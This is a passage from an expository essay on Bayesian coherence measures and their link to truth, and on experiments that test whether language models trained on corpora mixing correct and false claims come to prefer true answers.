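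The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler version, in which Jane says that Tweety is a bird, Carl says that Tweety cannot fly, and Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose we pick Tweety at random from a zoo with 100 animals. Fifty are birds, of which 45 can fly, four are penguins and one is an ostrich. The other fifty are two bats and 48 animals that cannot fly. Adding Rick's claim raises the Shogenji score from 0.19 to 3.8, while the probability that all the claims are true falls from 0.05 to 0.04. (The overlap score falls too, from 0.051 to 0.041. Adding a claim can never raise it, which some philosophers consider a defect.)

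But these are the probabilities before anyone has reported anything. Luc Bovens and Olsson pointed out in 2002 that the reports themselves are also evidence. Suppose each report is four times as probable when its claim is true. Given Jane's and Carl's reports, the probability that both are right is 0.18. Given Rick's report as well, the probability that all three are right is 0.40. Here Rick's report raises the probability by more than his extra claim lowers it. Klein and Warfield's argument therefore does not show that coherence among reports is useless.

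### A set of reports whose order reverses

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) found a problem that remains when the reports are taken into account. They assume n independent sources, each reporting a different claim. Each source makes its report with probability p if its claim is true and q if it is false, with p greater than q, so each has individual credibility. Let x = q/p. The sources are very reliable when x is near 0 and worthless when x is 1.

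Let a0 be the prior probability that none of the claims is false, a1 the prior probability that exactly one is false, and so on up to an. If exactly i claims are false, then n − i sources are reporting truths and i are reporting falsehoods. The probability of getting all n reports is then p^(n−i) × q^i, which equals p^n × x^i. Weighting each case by its prior probability and adding them up gives the overall probability of the reports:

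P(all n reports) = p^n × (a0 + a1 x + a2 x² + ... + an x^n)

The case in which every claim is true contributes p^n × a0. Dividing this by the total gives the posterior probability that all the claims are true:

P(all true | all n reports) = a0 / (a0 + a1 x + a2 x² + ... + an x^n)

If all the sources assert the same claim, their reports are either all true or all false, and this becomes the formula for agreeing witnesses.

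Now take two sets of three claims, with these prior probabilities:

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Set B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

When the sources are quite reliable, with x = 0.1, the posteriors are

A: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.030 + 0.001 + 0.00055) = 0.613

B: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.020 + 0.007 + 0.00005) = 0.649

When they are less reliable, with x = 0.5, the posteriors are

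A: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.150 + 0.025 + 0.06875) = 0.170

B: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.100 + 0.175 + 0.00625) = 0.151

So B is more likely than A to be true when the sources are reliable, and less likely when they are poor. Reliable sources seldom make two mistakes, so the main risk is that exactly one claim is false, and that is more probable in A. Poor sources often make two mistakes, and B has a large probability of exactly two false claims. The two denominators differ by 0.1x(1 − x)(1 − 5x), so the ranking reverses at x = 0.2, where a report is five times as probable if its claim is true as if it is false.

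Coherence depends only on the claims, so it is the same whoever reports them. A measure that ranks A as more coherent than B gives the wrong order for reliable sources, and one that ranks B higher gives the wrong order for unreliable ones. Bovens and Hartmann's argument therefore does not depend on a particular measure, and they also showed how to build similar cases with more than three claims.

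The result is weaker for pairs of claims. Which pair is more probably true can still change with the reliability of the sources if the pairs differ in the prior probability that both claims are true. If that probability is the same for both pairs, the pair with the lower prior probability that exactly one claim is true (a1) is more probably true at every level of reliability. All the coherence measures then in use also ranked that pair as more coherent.

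Bovens and Hartmann compare their theorem to Kenneth Arrow's result that no method of combining individual preferences satisfies a few reasonable conditions. The assumption they doubt most is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. A list of symptoms that all point to one disease is clearly more coherent than a list of symptoms that rarely occur together, but in more complicated cases there may be no answer as to which set is more coherent.

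### Olsson's theorem

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proved a separate theorem about the simplest kind of coherence, two witnesses making the same claim. As in the case of Jones and Smith, who both named Forbes, each witness is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, but here one witness's reliability reveals nothing about the other's. If each is reliable with probability r and the claim has a prior probability of h, its probability after both have made it is

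(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

Lowering the prior h makes the claim less probable to begin with, but it also makes two unreliable witnesses less likely to have hit on it by chance. The posterior is lowest when h = r/(1 + r), and it rises towards 1 as h falls from that point towards 0.

When both witnesses to a crime name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty depends on r and on the number of equally likely suspects. If r is 0.1, the probability is 0.33 with ten suspects and 0.41 with four. If r is 0.6, it is 0.97 with ten and 0.94 with four. The Shogenji score is 10 with ten suspects and 4 with four, so it ranks the two cases correctly only for the more reliable witnesses.

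Olsson proved that any measure that gives different scores to some cases of this kind will sometimes rank them in the wrong order. The theorem assumes that the witnesses are independent and individually credible, that r is the same in the cases compared, and that the measure depends only on the probabilities of the claims. The overlap measure avoids this error because it gives every such case a score of 1, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish an agreement that leaves the claim's probability at 0.33 from one that raises it to 0.97.

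"Other things equal" means something different in each theorem. Bovens and Hartmann compare sets that have the same prior probability of being entirely true, so they would not count Olsson's cases as a fair comparison. Olsson replies that this probability is too closely related to coherence to be one of the things held equal.

### Replies to the theorems

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, point out that a defender of coherence can call two sets equally coherent whenever their order of probability reverses. If the defender claims only that a more coherent set is more probably true, the claim does not apply to ties. Olsson makes the same point about Bovens and Hartmann's theorem.

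This is logically sound, but A and B do not look equally coherent. If the three claims in each set are interchangeable, learning that one is true raises the probability of each of the others from 0.28 to 0.53 in A, but lowers it from 0.42 to 0.28 in B. Both measures also rank A well above B, with Shogenji scores of 2.2 and 0.69 and overlap scores of 0.11 and 0.05. Even so, B is more likely to be true than A if the sources are reliable enough.

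Meijs and Douven have a similar example. One set consists of unrelated claims: this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, and today is Thursday. The claims in the other set are that a bird is black, that it is a crow, and that it has a lifelong mate. Meijs and Douven choose the probabilities so that the claims about the bird support one another and both sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true. At some levels of reliability, the unrelated claims are still more likely to all be true.

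They therefore suggest comparing only sets whose claims have the same separate probabilities. For two claims this works. If the separate probabilities are fixed, raising the probability that both claims are true raises both coherence scores, and it raises the posterior at every level of reliability. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample for larger sets, but it is possible to construct one for the two measures discussed here. In both sets below, every claim has a prior probability of 0.3:

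| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | Shogenji | Overlap | Posterior, x = 0.1 | Posterior, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set C | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 2.2 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Set D | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Both measures rank C as more coherent than D, but D is more likely to be true when the sources are reliable. A defender could still say that neither measure captures coherence properly.

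Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, gives a stricter set of conditions that does rescue the Shogenji measure. He holds three things equal: the product of the claims' separate probabilities, the probability p that a source reports a true claim, and the probability of receiving all the reports. By Bayes's theorem,

P(all true | all n reports) = P(all true) × p^n / P(all n reports)

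Under these conditions, P(all true) is the only term that can vary, both on the right-hand side and in the Shogenji measure, so the more coherent set is always more likely to be true. The conditions rule out comparing C with D, because the reports in C are more probable.

Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, showed that the conditions leave coherence some room to vary, contrary to Stefan Schubert's objection that they leave none. Suppose two unrelated claims each have a probability of 0.5, and the sources have p = 0.75 and q = 0.25. The probability that both claims are true can fall from 0.25 to 0.17 without breaking any of the conditions, but only if the claims' separate probabilities change to about 0.87 and 0.29.

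Schupbach also rejects Olsson's demand that we hold constant only what is completely separable from coherence. A researcher studying whether diet affects lung cancer should control for smoking, even though smoking affects what people eat. That seems right, but his conditions do little to help a learner with a corpus. Anyone who can check that the conditions hold already knows most of what Bayes's theorem requires, and when they hold, the Shogenji score is just P(all true) multiplied by a constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that adding such conditions could make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

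Another reply is to define reliability differently. Bovens and Hartmann define it as 1 − x, but Meijs and Douven note that one could use p alone, and that at least one definition prevents reversals between sets with the same prior probability of being entirely true. A new definition changes which sources count as equally reliable but not the posterior for given values of p and q, so the order of A and B by posterior still reverses at x = 0.2.

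### Weaker links between coherence and truth

A coherence measure that sometimes ranks sets of claims in the wrong order may still be useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is also the more probable one in most cases. How far this applies to a corpus depends on whether its claims resemble the simulated ones. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably our best available guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence.

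In *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, Roche defends the more modest claim that coherence implies some increase in the probability of truth. The increase may be small, and the claim provides no basis for preferring one coherent set over another.

Meijs and Douven also suggest that people may judge how well some claims fit together and then use that judgement to decide how probable they are, rather than calculating coherence from probabilities. This could explain an experiment in which over 80% of respondents thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the longer description fitted what they had read about her. Meijs and Douven think that sets of claims people judge coherent may still tend to be true in our world, but they leave this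 as an open empirical question and say they would not bet on it.

### Coherence as a sign of reliable sources

We might instead use coherence to judge whether the sources are reliable. In the example with ten suspects and four, this works better than using it to judge the claim. If r is 0.1, two matching reports raise the probability that a given witness is reliable to 0.17 with ten suspects and 0.13 with four. If r is 0.6, they raise it to 0.91 and 0.81. A match among ten suspects is therefore the better sign of reliability at both values of r, although when r is 0.1 the person named is less likely to be guilty with ten suspects than with four.

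*Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (Olsson and Schubert, 2007) studied the most basic case and found that a higher score on the Shogenji measure, and on several others, means the sources are more likely to be reliable. Most other measures failed this test, except in a trivial sense. *Coherence reasoning and reliability* (Schubert, 2012) extended the analysis to any finite number of witnesses whose reports are equivalent, and found that only the Shogenji measure passed.

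But equivalent reports all make the same claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Schubert also proved that no measure of coherence indicates reliability in general. A learner could therefore use the Shogenji measure to compare groups of independent authors who all make the same claim, provided the authors started out equally likely to be reliable. The measure is not guaranteed to indicate reliability when the authors make different claims that fit together.

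### What a method would need to know about its sources

A method that scores sets of claims by coherence, such as one that uses a language model's own predictions to judge how well the claims fit together, would first need a rough value for x. Choosing between A and B only requires knowing whether each report is more or less than five times as probable when its claim is true as when it is false. But authors in a corpus differ in reliability, and a less coherent set of claims from careful authors can easily be more probable than a more coherent set from careless ones.

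The method would also need information about how the errors are distributed. A, B, C and D differ in how often one, two or all three of their claims are false, and a single coherence score does not show this. If a set is likely to contain exactly one false claim, even good sources may not reveal it.

Finally, the method would need information about whether the authors are independent. Suppose x is 0.1 and the claims in A are interchangeable, but only the first author has looked at the facts. The other two have read the first author's claim and added whatever fits, whether or not it is true. Their reports provide no evidence, and the probability that all three claims are true is 0.14 instead of 0.61. The coherence score is the same in both cases because the claims have not changed.

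## Models trained on right and wrong answers to the same problems

Next-word training does not score a set of claims for coherence, and it gives a model no information about which authors are careful or who copied whom. It could still favour true answers if they are easier than false ones to predict from the rest of the corpus. Krestnikov ran the most direct test of this so far, training models from scratch on a corpus containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problems.

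### The corpus

For the main experiments, a program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appears twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format, so a model cannot use format or frequency to tell which is right.

In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. The program replaces a step with a plausible mistake chosen separately for each problem. For 3(2x + 5) − 4x, the correct solution ends with 2x + 15, and the wrong one might end with 2x + 11. In the other version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5.

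Krestnikov trained models with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters on these corpora, and models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on larger corpora of the same kind. The models saw no other text, so they had to learn mathematics from a set of solutions, half of which were wrong.

### Counting every possible error

Comparing the probability a model gives to the right answer with the probability it gives to a wrong one can overstate the model's ability to tell them apart when errors can take many forms. Suppose a problem has four possible wrong answers, and the model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but not which mistake goes with which problem. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. The right answer is four times as probable as any single wrong one, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training text.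 With twelve possible errors, the average in this corpus, the right answer would be twelve times as probable.

Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the program could have written:

share = P(right answer) / (P(right answer) + P(wrong answer 1) + P(wrong answer 2) + ...)

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. A model that had memorised the one wrong answer in the corpus would give it 0.5 and the other three 0, and would also score 0.5. A model that only copies frequencies therefore scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors can take.

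The table gives both measures for random errors, but only the share for the consistent false rule. "Pairs won" is the percentage of problems on which the model rated the right solution above the single wrong one in the corpus.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
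| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters the right answer gets 59.0% against random errors, which is a real but much smaller advantage than 87.4% suggests. Against one consistent false rule it gets no advantage at any size. (The last column covers only problems whose right and wrong solutions have the same length. On all problems the share is 43.5% to 48.8%, because the false rule tends to produce shorter solutions, and shorter text is usually more probable.)

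Small models have not learned the mathematics well enough for this measure to detect a preference, so their low shares do not mean that they preferred random errors to the truth. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on a related corpus with no false solutions, it gave the right answer only 64.1% of the time and otherwise gave wrong answers it had never encountered. At 86 million parameters, the figure was 99.7%. In another corpus, where each problem is solved either correctly or wrongly but not both, the advantage of correct answers over random errors appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

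Even 59% may overstate the preference, because the sum includes only the wrong answers that the program could have generated. If a model gave 50% to the right answer, 35% to those wrong answers and 15% to other strings, its share would be 59% without any preference for the truth. The experiments do not rule this out. A model trained only on correct solutions scores close to 100%, but nothing in its training would lead it to spread probability over errors of any kind.

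### Why the most probable answer is often right

The share is designed to exclude the main benefit of scattered errors, which is that the true answer can be the most common one even if most sources are wrong. A model that copies frequencies has this benefit whenever someone asks only for its most probable answer.

Krestnikov tested this by having the models write out solutions, choosing the most probable next character each time. The models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with the consistent false rule. The gap was largest in factoring, at 70.4% against 38.3%. Neither group solved any multi-step arithmetic problems.

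Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, separated the two effects more clearly. They simulated 100 experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing was right over 80% of the time when it gave its most probable answer. But when the researchers drew answers at random according to the model's probabilities, accuracy stayed close to 20%. The model had learned roughly how often each answer occurred, and the higher accuracy came from choosing the most frequent one. *Transcendence* had already proved a simpler case, that a model trained on a single expert who sometimes answers at random can do better than that expert if it sticks closely to its most probable answers.

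Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained a version of GPT-2 on web text in which half of the tokens to be predicted were random. Its loss on clean text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each correct token, rose from 2.87 to 3.59. They describe this as a modest increase. But a model that exactly matched the frequencies in its training data would give half its probability to random tokens, which would halve the probability of each correct token and raise the loss by the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The actual rise was 0.72, so this model also seems to have followed the frequencies, with no extra preference for the correct text.

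Krestnikov's 59% is therefore unusual in suggesting a preference beyond frequency. The preference persisted when the corpus contained more errors. With two random errors for every correct solution, the right answer got 44.9%, compared with the 33.3% expected from copying frequencies. With four errors, it got 36.1%, compared with an expected 20%. When answer lengths were matched, the 36.1% fell to 31.4%.

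### When the errors follow one rule

Most of this advantage depends on errors being hard to predict. When all the wrong answers follow a single false rule, each problem has one right and one wrong answer, both equally common and both predictable from the problem. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" would not change any frequency in the corpus. The rules may differ in other ways, such as simplicity, but agreement among solutions cannot show which rule is true.

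If one rule is more common in the corpus, the model follows that rule. Krestnikov varied the proportions for the smallest model, using the corpus with one solution per problem. The pair comparison is fair here because there is only one wrong answer to compare.

| Correct and false solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the false answer wins |
|---|---|
| 50% correct, 50% false | 52.8% |
| 40% correct, 60% false | 72.2% |
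| 30% correct, 70% false | 85.3% |
| 20% correct, 80% false | 90.4% |

Each percentage is the share of problems on which the model favoured the false answer, so 72.2% is not the probability it gave that answer. A model that copied frequencies perfectly would favour the false answer on every problem once false answers were in the majority. The smallest model probably didn't do so because it had learned both rules imperfectly.

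A false system need not be consistent with itself for a model to learn it. In one of Krestnikov's smaller tests, addition always gave a result one too high and subtraction a result two too low. These rules contradict each other, since subtracting a number should undo adding it. The smallest model still favoured the right answer in only 49.0% of pairs. It could predict each false answer separately, and the conflict between the rules made no difference. Coherence among claims seems to matter less in next-word training than whether each claim is predictable.

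Models did favor the right answer over one false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. The right answer scored 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, with answer lengths matched. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps the true rule had more support from the rest of the corpus, because any later multiplications followed it.

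Some other evidence suggests that support of this kind helps. When Krestnikov built checks from other areas of mathematics into the problems with a consistent false rule, the right answer won 70.9% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5% at 86 million, compared with about half without the checks. When correct problems from other areas were added to make up a quarter of the corpus, the right answer's share of pairs won on differentiation problems rose from 35% to 56%, although the benefit was smaller when they made up half. These tests used only the pair comparison, which may make the model look better than it is if the checks allow a false solution to take several forms. But they come closest to what a defender of coherence would hope to see, a false belief losing because it conflicts with other claims in the corpus.

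### The compression explanation

Krestnikov designed the experiments around an idea about compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in fewer bits, so training resembles a search for a short description of the corpus. The correct solutions follow from a few rules, which the description needs to state only once. Random errors make the description longer because it has to list them problem by problem. But a consistent false rule may be as short as the true one. Compression should therefore favour truth over random errors, but not over a consistent falsehood.

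The main results roughly fit this prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models learn whatever they can predict. To distinguish the two, Krestnikov tested whether the preference for truth grows as the false system takes longer to describe.

One experiment used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. The right answer won 47% of paired comparisons with one rule, 79% with two, and 90% with ten. This was the central evidence in an earlier version of the paper. But two rules can produce two different wrong answers, which split the probability of error between them. When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the wrong answers, the total was almost the same with two rules (47.8%) as with one (47.9%), and it fell to 38.7% with ten.

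The other experiment used a single false rule but made it longer. The rule took a product and added an amount from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% with one entry to 71.8% with 64. Against all the wrong answers the table could produce, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that has not learned the table spreads its probability over many entries, so comparing the right answer with only one of them inflates the right answer's share.

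Krestnikov withdrew the claims that preference depends on description length, that the effect appears at every model size, and that consistent errors do worse than chance because the text is simple. Compression may still explain the results, but no experiment has shown that it causes them.

A third experiment better supports predictability. It used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and varied only how each wrong answer in the corpus was chosen from a set of about 17. When the choice was random, the right answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8%. When the choice followed a pattern that the models could learn, based on the last digit of one number in the problem, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the choice followed a fixed pattern that the models never learned, the share was 53.2% to 56.1%, much like random choice. A pattern in the wrong answers therefore lowers the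 share only if the model can learn it.

The result is good evidence that a learnable pattern removes the advantage of truth, but weak evidence that these models preferred the false pattern. At 474 million parameters, the right answer had 43.4% of the total, but it beat the wrong answer selected by the pattern by roughly 64 to 36. If these averages held for a single problem, the right answer would have a probability of 43%, the selected wrong answer 24%, and the other wrong answers together about 32%. The models may have been less sure of the mathematics, especially since the corpora did not contain identical problems.

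### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can list every possible error. To test ordinary text, Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced the names of people, places and other things. One version swapped each name for a random name of the same type. The other used the same replacement everywhere, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. In that version, names that belonged together in the original still appeared together.

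After training on equal amounts of original and consistently swapped text, the models rated the original paragraph above the swapped one in 45.9% to 48.7% of new pairs. As with the false rule in mathematics, they showed no preference for the truth, though answer lengths were not matched in this test.

With random swaps, the original won about 70% of pairs, but this is not evidence of a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight replaced names, which allows an enormous number of false versions, so the original would win almost every pair even if the model merely copied frequencies. Krestnikov also tried paragraphs with only one replaced name, for which about 2,800 alternatives could be listed. Even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia text gave the correct name only 5.6% of the total probability, which is too little for the measure to be useful. It is therefore still unknown whether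 training favours truth over scattered errors in natural text, beyond the effect of frequency.

### Other experiments with random errors

Most studies of arithmetic find that models can learn a true rule despite scattered errors. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four-digit additions and replaced 5% of the answers with random numbers. After 4,000 training steps, the models gave the correct answer to nearly 100% of the problems whose training answers had been corrupted. They memorised the errors only later. Even then, the researchers could read the first digit of the correct answer from a middle layer about half the time.

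Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, went much further and made 80% of the answers wrong. Their networks learned modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. The researchers spread the errors evenly over the 112 possible wrong answers, so each wrong answer had only a 0.7% chance of appearing, compared with 20% for the right answer. The networks answered poorly because they had memorised so many errors. But when the researchers kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, the networks solved new problems almost perfectly.

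This is a case of latent knowledge, but Liu and Lu knew what to look for because mathematicians had already worked out what a correct solution looks like in a similar network. Their more general method, which did not use this information, recovered less. They also found that networks learned the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones early in training, so the order that Du and colleagues observed does not always hold.

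*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compared random errors with more regular ones. Its models learned addition partly from their own answers, to which the researchers added mistakes. Changing a final digit by one or dropping digits did more damage than replacing the whole answer with a random number. This supports the view that systematic errors do more harm than scattered ones, although the more regular mistakes here did not follow a single rule.

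### Models that already know the answer

Developers often train an existing model further on new text, when it has already learned many facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 52 well-known facts, each paired with one plausible false alternative. The models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases when 10% of the new text was false, in 27% to 33% when half was false, and in over 55% when at least 90% was false. False answers became much more common as the share of false text rose, but equal exposure did not produce an even split, probably because the models had already learned the correct answers.

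Such a head start can disappear. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that received altered versions of facts it knew. Afterwards, it gave only the correct answer for 12.2% of those facts, only the false one for 29.1%, and both, depending on the prompt, for 37.2%. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each chosen capital city. The models then preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests.

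A model can also keep both sides of a contradiction without settling it. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on pairs of biographies that disagreed about where a person had studied or worked. The models moved towards a confident answer through most of their layers and became uncertain only in the last few. The people were invented, so neither biography was true, and the experiment shows only how a model stores a conflict.

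Krestnikov's models had no previous knowledge and saw little besides the disputed problems. Large commercial models learn from far more varied text, in which a false rule about brackets would conflict with textbooks, working computer code and correct solutions. These conflicts could make models favour the truth more strongly than they did in the experiments, but many popular misconceptions don't conflict with other text in this way. The text in the experiments also gave no sign of which solutions came from more reliable sources.

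## Corpora whose authors differ in reliability

Ordinary text often contains signs of which authors to believe. A web page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second. Next-word training might therefore reward a model for keeping track of reliability, even though nobody has labelled authors as reliable or unreliable.

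This idea assumes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They looked for evidence in a collection of articles labeled by whether each event mentioned had happened. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, from 2,913 articles, 2.09% were false. If false mentions were spread independently, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

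This is weak evidence, because if one mention in an article is false, the probability that another is also false is only 4.3% (0.0009/0.0209). The labels also do not measure whether the author was right. They come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged each event from the text alone, ignoring anything else they knew. An event therefore counts as false if the article says it did not happen. An accurate report about a cancelled festival could contain a dozen such events without a single false statement.

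### Why a hidden variable helps prediction

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial corpus in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each example has four tokens that form two subject-attribute pairs, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the examples and chosen at random in the rest, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo".

Consider a model that has memorised the correct attributes and has to predict the last token. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all N attributes. Its loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual token) is then −log ρ on a true example and log N − log(1 − ρ) on a random one. If it knows which kind of example it is reading, these losses fall to 0 and log N. Weighting each saving by how often it occurs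 gives

average saving = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain we are about whether an example is true before reading it. The formula is exact only in the limit of large N, because a random attribute is occasionally correct. The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. To make this saving, the model only has to check the first pair against its memory. "France Paris" almost certainly begins a true example, because a random choice would rarely be Paris.

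When the researchers trained a one-layer model on text that was 99% true, it learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even after a false pair. A probe could reliably separate true from false examples using the model's activations only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair, which lowered its loss. This happened later when the text was 99.9% true and never happened when all of it was true.

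The researchers traced the mechanism in a simplified version of the model. After "France", the activations include a signal for the attribute the model predicts. If the next token matches, much of that signal cancels out and the activations shrink. A standard step called normalisation then rescales them to a fixed size, which magnifies whatever is left, including the prediction for the second attribute. This cancellation doesn't happen after a false pair, so the prediction is less confident.

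Models trained on ordinary text behave in a partly similar way. In Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the two phases overlapped. The model completed 24% of test facts correctly after 3,000 training steps, 66% after 20,000 and 88% at the end. Over the same period, the score of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.75 and then 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers found no evidence that normalisation produced this signal, which emerged gradually over many layers.

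They also had a version of Llama 3 complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that the model continues whatever pattern it finds in the prompt.

### What if the false statements agreed?

In the artificial corpus, a subject's "true" attribute is its most frequent one, even when most of the text is false, because the program picks false attributes at random.

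Now suppose that the false examples all come from authors who share one mistaken set of beliefs, so that France always goes with Lima and Japan with Oslo. A model that has identified which kind of example it is reading can predict the last token perfectly in both cases. Tracking the hidden variable therefore improves prediction by the same amount as before, the binary entropy of ρ. But the variable now indicates which of two belief systems the author holds, and nothing in the corpus marks one of them as true. If 60% of the examples follow the mistaken system, that system would be true under a definition based on frequency. Krestnikov found the same symmetry between a correct and a false rule in mathematics.

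Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods are not uniformly random and that real facts constrain one another in ways their corpus leaves out. The corpus also makes reliability all or nothing, whereas people who are wrong about one thing are usually right about most others. Someone who thinks knuckle-cracking causes arthritis is probably no less accurate than average about geography or cooking. Co-occurrence can help a model recognise a conspiracy theory, which tends to appear alongside others, but it helps much less with an isolated misconception that sensible people hold.

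### Groups of truthful authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that no author is right about everything. To have a general notion of truth, a model must connect authors who are right about different subjects, such as a health agency and a newspaper. According to their persona hypothesis, truthful authors share features that let a model group them, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model infers from the context which group an author belongs to and continues the text accordingly.

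They tested the part about training data on artificial arithmetic equations. Each operator has a true and a false meaning. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 (addition) or incorrectly give 1 (subtraction). Every equation begins with its author's name. In one version of the corpus, some authors use each operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, while others use it at most 20% of the time. In another version, each author is truthful about a different set of operators, so no group is truthful in general.

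To test whether a model would extend an author's reputation to a new subject, the researchers left out every equation that certain authors had written for one operator. When the corpus contained a truthful group, the model favoured the true meaning of the missing operator for an author truthful about the other three, and the false meaning for an untruthful author. Without such a group, it favoured the false meaning even for the most truthful author, because the most similar author in the training data had used the false meaning for that operator.

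The model learned the habits of both the truthful and the untruthful group. Before it wrote an answer, probes on its activations recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, whichever author's name came first. They did much worse on the answers to unrelated operations. So the model seems to compute both answers and then choose between them according to the author. In this setup both meanings are about equally easy to compute, and the author's name is always given, which makes the task easier than it is with real text.

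Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA and tested it on the other 20%. Some models learned the true answers and others learned the false ones. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers afterwards:

| Answers used in fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
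| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False | 10% | 7% | 31% |

The questions are largely unrelated, so learning that blood type does not affect personality could hardly teach a model about the climate. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary trivia questions did not help. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training made Alpaca answer as a truthful or an untruthful author would. But they note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn to answer "no" without learning anything about truth. On the other set of misconceptions, the rise from 54% to 59% was within the margin of error, and only the fall after untruthful training was clear.

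If the persona hypothesis is right, a few correct answers may be enough to steer a model towards truthful authors. Training on a fifth of TruthfulQA worked about as well as training on four fifths. But the correct answers came from an answer key, and false answers steered the model towards untruthful authors just as easily. A model may be able to learn groups of authors from the corpus, but it needs outside information to identify the truthful group.

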